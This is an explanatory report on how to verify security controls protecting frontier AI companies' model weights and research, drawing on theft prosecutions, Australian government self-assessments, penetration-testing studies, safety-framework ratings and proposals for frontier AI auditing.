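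The Ding indictment is also a favourable account of Google's security. Under US law, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so prosecutors had a good reason to list every measure they could. The list establishes that the controls existed, not that they were strong. A reviewer who checked them one at a time might have rated Google highly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn against this kind of mistake, in which an assessor judges a whole organisation by examining one component in isolation. A test that combined domains would have had a better chance of exposing the weak points.

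Losses should be expected even at well-covered companies. In the first calculation, the invented company still had a 34 percent chance of a breach each year with all four domains covered. If half of a large group of such companies had full coverage and the other half had the gap in personnel security, about 35 percent of the companies with a breach would have had every domain covered. One case like Ding's therefore doesn't show that coverage is pointless, and one breach at a company with a gap wouldn't prove that the gap caused it.

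Public cases are also a selected sample, because a theft has to be noticed before anyone can report it. Suppose 100 companies with poor monitoring suffer 20 thefts a year and notice two, while 100 companies with good monitoring suffer ten and notice seven. The second group is safer, but it would account for seven of the nine known thefts, so public cases would make it look less safe.

Prosecution narrows the sample further because it requires evidence. Alfozan's case involves a recorder and Ding's involves files in a personal account, both of which investigators could seize. A researcher who memorises a technique and explains it to a new employer may leave nothing to find. Court cases probably undercount this kind of theft and can't establish how common it is compared with hidden microphones or copied files.

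The two cases also don't show how the risk varies by nationality. Both defendants are foreign nationals, but American investigators and prosecutors have put particular effort into foreign threats to AI companies, so the cases are not a representative sample. They would be a poor basis for a hiring policy.

The cases are more useful for finding specific weaknesses than for ranking domains. A company can ask whether it would notice somebody entering an executive meeting room without permission, or whether its investigators would search two years of logs after the first suspicious upload. If the answer to either question is no, the company has found something to fix, whether or not the same weakness caused the loss at OpenAI or Google.

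## Checking that the coverage is real

A company can have a risk register with an owner in every row and still leave its doors unlocked. Anyone who has to judge its protection, such as a board member, a customer or an outside auditor, needs evidence that the controls exist and work. They can gather it in four steps:

1. Compare the asset list with what exists.
2. Trace sample attack routes to a named owner and a control.
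3. Test the controls.
4. Report the results by domain.

A reviewer who goes straight to testing will test only the controls on assets that the company remembered to list.

### Assets and routes

The reviewer should compare the list with what actually exists, in both directions. To test whether the list is accurate, she picks ten items from it and looks for them. To test whether it is complete, she picks ten things from the building or the network, such as a server, a shared folder or a contractor's badge, and looks for them on the list. The second check is usually more useful for security because it can find forgotten copies, which nobody is protecting.

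Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many copies neither search found. Suppose a scan of the company's storage finds 40 copies of model weights, and a survey of research teams finds 30, including 20 that the scan also found. The scan found two-thirds of the copies in the survey. If it also found two-thirds of all copies, there are about 60. The two searches found 50 together, so about ten are still missing. The real number is probably higher if both searches tend to miss the same copies, such as those on personal laptops.

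For the second step, the reviewer can take at least one route from each of the nine categories in RAND's catalogues. She asks who is responsible for the route, then asks that person for the control and a recent record of it working. The results might look like this:

| Route | Named owner | Claimed control | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten copy of the weights | Head of infrastructure | Monthly scan of all storage | The scan leaves out a test cluster |
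| Bribed contractor | None; personnel and purchasing each name the other | Screening by the agency | The contract doesn't require screening |
| Microphone in a meeting room | Site security manager | Monthly search | The last recorded search was five months ago |

The reviewer can reach all three findings by asking questions and reading records, without technical tools. "The ICT team" shouldn't count as a named owner, because a team can't answer in person for a missed deadline.

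### Tests for each domain

A written policy is the weakest evidence that a control works. Records are better, and a live test is usually best. To check the rule that access ends when someone leaves, the reviewer could compare the departure dates of the 20 people who left most recently with the dates their accounts closed, then try one of their old badges at the door.

| Domain | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
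| Physical | Visitors need an appointment and an escort | Send a tester with a false work order |
| Personnel | The company screens everyone with access | Compare the screening files with the access list, including contractors |
| ICT | Only a few accounts can copy the weights | Try to copy a dummy file from an account that should fail |
| Information | Only named people can learn the training recipe | Ask the in-house AI assistant about it from an outsider's account |
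| Governance | A duty officer can act at any hour | Report an invented incident at night and time the response |

Personnel security is the hardest to test. The reviewer can confirm that the company carried out its checks, but cannot tell how many well-prepared spies passed them. A company can send its recruiters an application under a false identity, but this tests only one kind of deception.

ISO recommends penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into digital systems. Passing one test is limited evidence that a control works, because a control that fails one time in five will still pass ten tests in a row about 11 percent of the time.

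### A scorecard that keeps the domains apart

Suppose a reviewer tests 100 controls at an invented company.

| Domain | Controls tested | Worked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Personnel | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| ICT | 55 | 52 | 95% |
| Information | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Governance | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| **All** | **100** | **85** | **85%** |

The total of 85 percent looks good mainly because more than half the controls are in ICT security. Giving every domain equal weight lowers the score to 75 percent, which still hides that most personnel controls failed.

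The total is also a poor guide to improvement. It rises to 88 percent whether the company repairs its three failed ICT controls or three failed personnel controls, but the personnel repairs also double the share of personnel controls that work, to 60 percent. A board that sees only the total can't tell which repairs the company made.

The reviewer should therefore report each domain's score, starting with the lowest. Even a domain score gives every control equal weight, so the report should also name any failed control that was the only defence on a route to a valuable asset.

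### Maturity levels in ISO 22340

Many organisations rate their security by maturity, meaning how completely and consistently they run it. ISO offers a four-level model for organisations that don't already have a suitable one.

| Level | Controls | Working habits |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | Some are in place, but staff don't understand them well | Informal and dependent on a few people |
| Substantial | Most are in place | Named responsibilities and written policies, but perhaps no written procedures |
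| Full | All are in place and part of normal work | Regular risk assessments and consistent practice |
| Excelled | All work together and exceed their goals | Numerical measures, long-term plans and quick adaptation |

ISO's template has one row for each of the five domains and no row for an overall rating. The invented company might rate itself "full" in ICT security and "partial" in personnel security, and a reader would see both ratings.

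Like the controls in ISO/IEC 27001, the levels don't refer to any particular attacker, so an AI developer should state which of RAND's attacker grades it had in mind when it chose each rating.

### Australia's results for 2024–25

Australia publishes results for its government as a whole. The Department of Home Affairs' *Reporting* page records that 100 departments and agencies submitted self-assessments for 2024–25 under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF). In November 2024, the government replaced the maturity levels used in these assessments with ratings of effective, moderate or low compliance.

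Overall, 92 percent rated themselves effective, 8 percent moderate and none low, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Assessment Report 2024–25*. The scores by domain were less even. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* gives the highest and lowest:

| Domain | Effective | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (highest) | 96% | Not given | Not given |
| Technology (lowest) | 79% | 17% | 4% |
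| **Overall rating** | **92%** | **8%** | **0%** |

The other four domains (governance, risk, personnel and physical) fell between 79 and 96 percent. Since there were 100 entities, 21 were less than effective in technology but only eight were overall. At least 13 entities were therefore rated "effective" overall despite a weaker result in technology. Four rated themselves "low" in technology, and none of those was "low" overall.

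A second survey suggests that the technology ratings may be generous. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, found that only 22 percent of entities had reached the required level on the Essential Eight technical measures, even with credit for alternative controls. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because this survey covered 79 other public bodies as well as 101 departments and agencies of the same kind. But 22 percent of 180 is about 40, so at most about 40 of the 101 departments and agencies reached the level. In the PSPF results, 79 of 100 were effective in technology. Part of the gap may arise because the technology domain also covers things like managing old equipment.

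*Management of cyber security* (2026), an audit by the Australian National Audit Office, found more direct evidence of the problem in the department that runs the parliament's computer network. Seven of the department's Essential Eight strategies fell below the required standard. It relied on alternative controls for all seven, and the auditors judged these inadequate. The PSPF scoring does not penalise an entity for relying on alternatives, and the Department of Home Affairs does not require evidence for the ratings. The parliamentary department had little evidence for its earlier self-assessments, although it tested controls for the latest one.

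Its asset inventories were also out of date, and a working group meant to coordinate its security had not met during the 12 months the auditors examined, according to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*. A reviewer could have found either problem on the first day by asking for the inventory and the minutes.

In an earlier audit, ANAO checked three entities that had reported fully implementing at least one mandatory strategy in 2018–19. Two were wrong about one of their strategies. One of the two was the Attorney-General's Department, which administered the PSPF at the time, so a poor understanding of the rules probably does not fully explain the errors. Three entities are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

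A parliamentary committee shared the auditors' concern about "persistent optimism bias" and asked the government to consider outside checks, according to iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity*. IDM reports that the government now plans a pilot to verify some of the 2024–25 self-assessments. An AI company's customers can similarly ask for the evidence behind two or three ratings they choose.

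### Tests that cross domains

Tests within one domain can miss weaknesses between domains. In a combined test, a team tries to reach an asset using any mix of physical entry, deception and computer access that the company has agreed to.

For example, a tester phones reception, claims to be a cooling engineer and books a visit. She arrives the next day with a printed work order and persuades a cleaner to open an empty meeting room. She connects a small computer to a network socket there, and a colleague outside uses it to search for a dummy file labelled as a secret training recipe. Reception could notice that nobody had confirmed the visit, and the network team could notice an unknown device. The test measures whether the two departments tell each other what they noticed, and whether the testers get the file.

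If a guard stops the tester at the door, the controls behind it remain untested. The company can then let her in and continue the test from the next step. A later test can start with an ordinary employee's badge and account, to find out how far a bribed employee could get.

Such a team needs several kinds of specialist. *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies* (Dimkov, 2012) treats physical, digital and social defences as separate domains that each require different expertise. Experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-tier tests of AI systems and their infrastructure as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Irregular, one of the firms behind the study, helped design the interviews and sells such tests, so it had a commercial interest in that result.

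### The laptop thefts at Twente

In *Laptop theft*, Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel of the University of Twente in the Netherlands studied this kind of attack using real staff and real offices. They targeted laptops because these are easy to remove and hide.

Trajce Dimkov lent 30 laptops to randomly chosen staff and asked them to chain the machines to their desks, lock their doors when they went out and set a password, according to IamExpat's *How secure is your security?*. Students then tried to steal the laptops. *Stealing for science* (2012) reports that 30 of their 60 attempts succeeded. Some staff had left their doors unlocked. In other cases, the students posed as technicians or talked a cleaner or caretaker into opening the door. Some said they had left their own laptop in a supervisor's office and urgently needed it for an assignment.

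Dimkov gave his instructions to the people who borrowed the laptops, but cleaners and caretakers could undo one of the main precautions by opening a door. A company that trains only the staff who handle secrets may have the same weakness.

The 50 percent success rate is imprecise. The true rate could plausibly lie between about 38 and 62 percent if the attempts were independent, and they may not have been, because the students may have learned from one another. The rate also comes from a university, where many outsiders walk around every day, so an AI company with turnstiles and escorts should do better. A thief who takes a laptop still has to get past its password, or its encryption if it has any, to read what is on it.

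Tests like these deceive people who have done nothing wrong. In *Two Methodologies for Physical Penetration Testing Using Social Engineering* (2010), the Twente researchers and a colleague require that a test be realistic, treat employees with respect, avoid disrupting their work, be repeatable, and leave a record of what the testers did.

Realism and respect can conflict. A real recruiter might threaten an employee's family, but a tester shouldn't. An AI company can write such limits into the plan, along with a ban on bribes and on touching the real weights. It also needs permission from the building's owner and any cloud provider. Testers should carry a letter with the number of someone who can confirm the test, in case a guard calls the police. The final report should describe how the cleaner came to open the door without naming the cleaner, because staff who fear punishment may stop reporting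 their mistakes.

### What outsiders can see of AI companies

Customers and governments usually can't run tests like these at an AI company, so they often have to rely on what it publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

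| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk treatment includes both security against model theft and safeguards against misuse by customers, so its 21 percent score does not measure security alone. The governance results are more directly relevant to whether anyone inside a company checks its claims. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

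These ratings are based on documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its published commitments, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company might also have strong security but publish little about it to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to omit an alarm's location, but it doesn't explain omitting who audits the alarms. The benchmark comes largely from SaferAI, which also did the scoring, and companies have since revised their frameworks. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the policy that had scored 34 percent.

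A developer's tested practice can differ a lot from its commitments. Bengio and colleagues reported that some developers had made commitments corresponding to RAND's level 3, but the assessments Mehta described placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below it. A commitment may be a goal for a later date, so the two reports don't prove that anyone broke a promise. But they suggest that a customer should ask which level a company has reached, who assessed it and when.

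### Frontier AI auditing

To give outsiders better evidence, Brundage and colleagues proposed frontier AI auditing, in which independent experts would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. The auditors would examine digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, with access to records and staff interviews as well as models.

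The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit provides. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and current practice achieves no more than this. At the second, they see more confidential information and consider risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet.

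The proposal covers theft of models and user data, but its three components don't match the security domains. Staff vetting and building security are not separate components. An auditor could examine them as part of governance or hardware, or could concentrate on servers and written policies instead. A company that commissions such an audit should therefore list the domains in the contract.

Audit findings can go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they change. A finding that all weights sit in one guarded building, for example, should lapse when the company starts using a second one. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and the companies they audit, since an auditor who depends on a developer for next year's fee has a reason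 to be lenient.

A detailed audit report would also help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version to the board and sometimes to regulators, and a summary to the public. In Australia, ANAO similarly gave the parliamentary department technical details that it left out of the published audit.

### The American deadlines

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The agreement builds on voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

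A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before its auditor has examined anything. The auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may need changes in February.

None of these announced terms commits a company to an audit that covers every security domain. "Internal controls" could include guards, staff vetting and compartments, or it could mean only model tests and network security. The January standards may settle this. Until then, customers can ask each company whether its auditor will visit data centres and offices, examine screening files for staff and contractors, test access to the weights, and check who can read the most valuable research.
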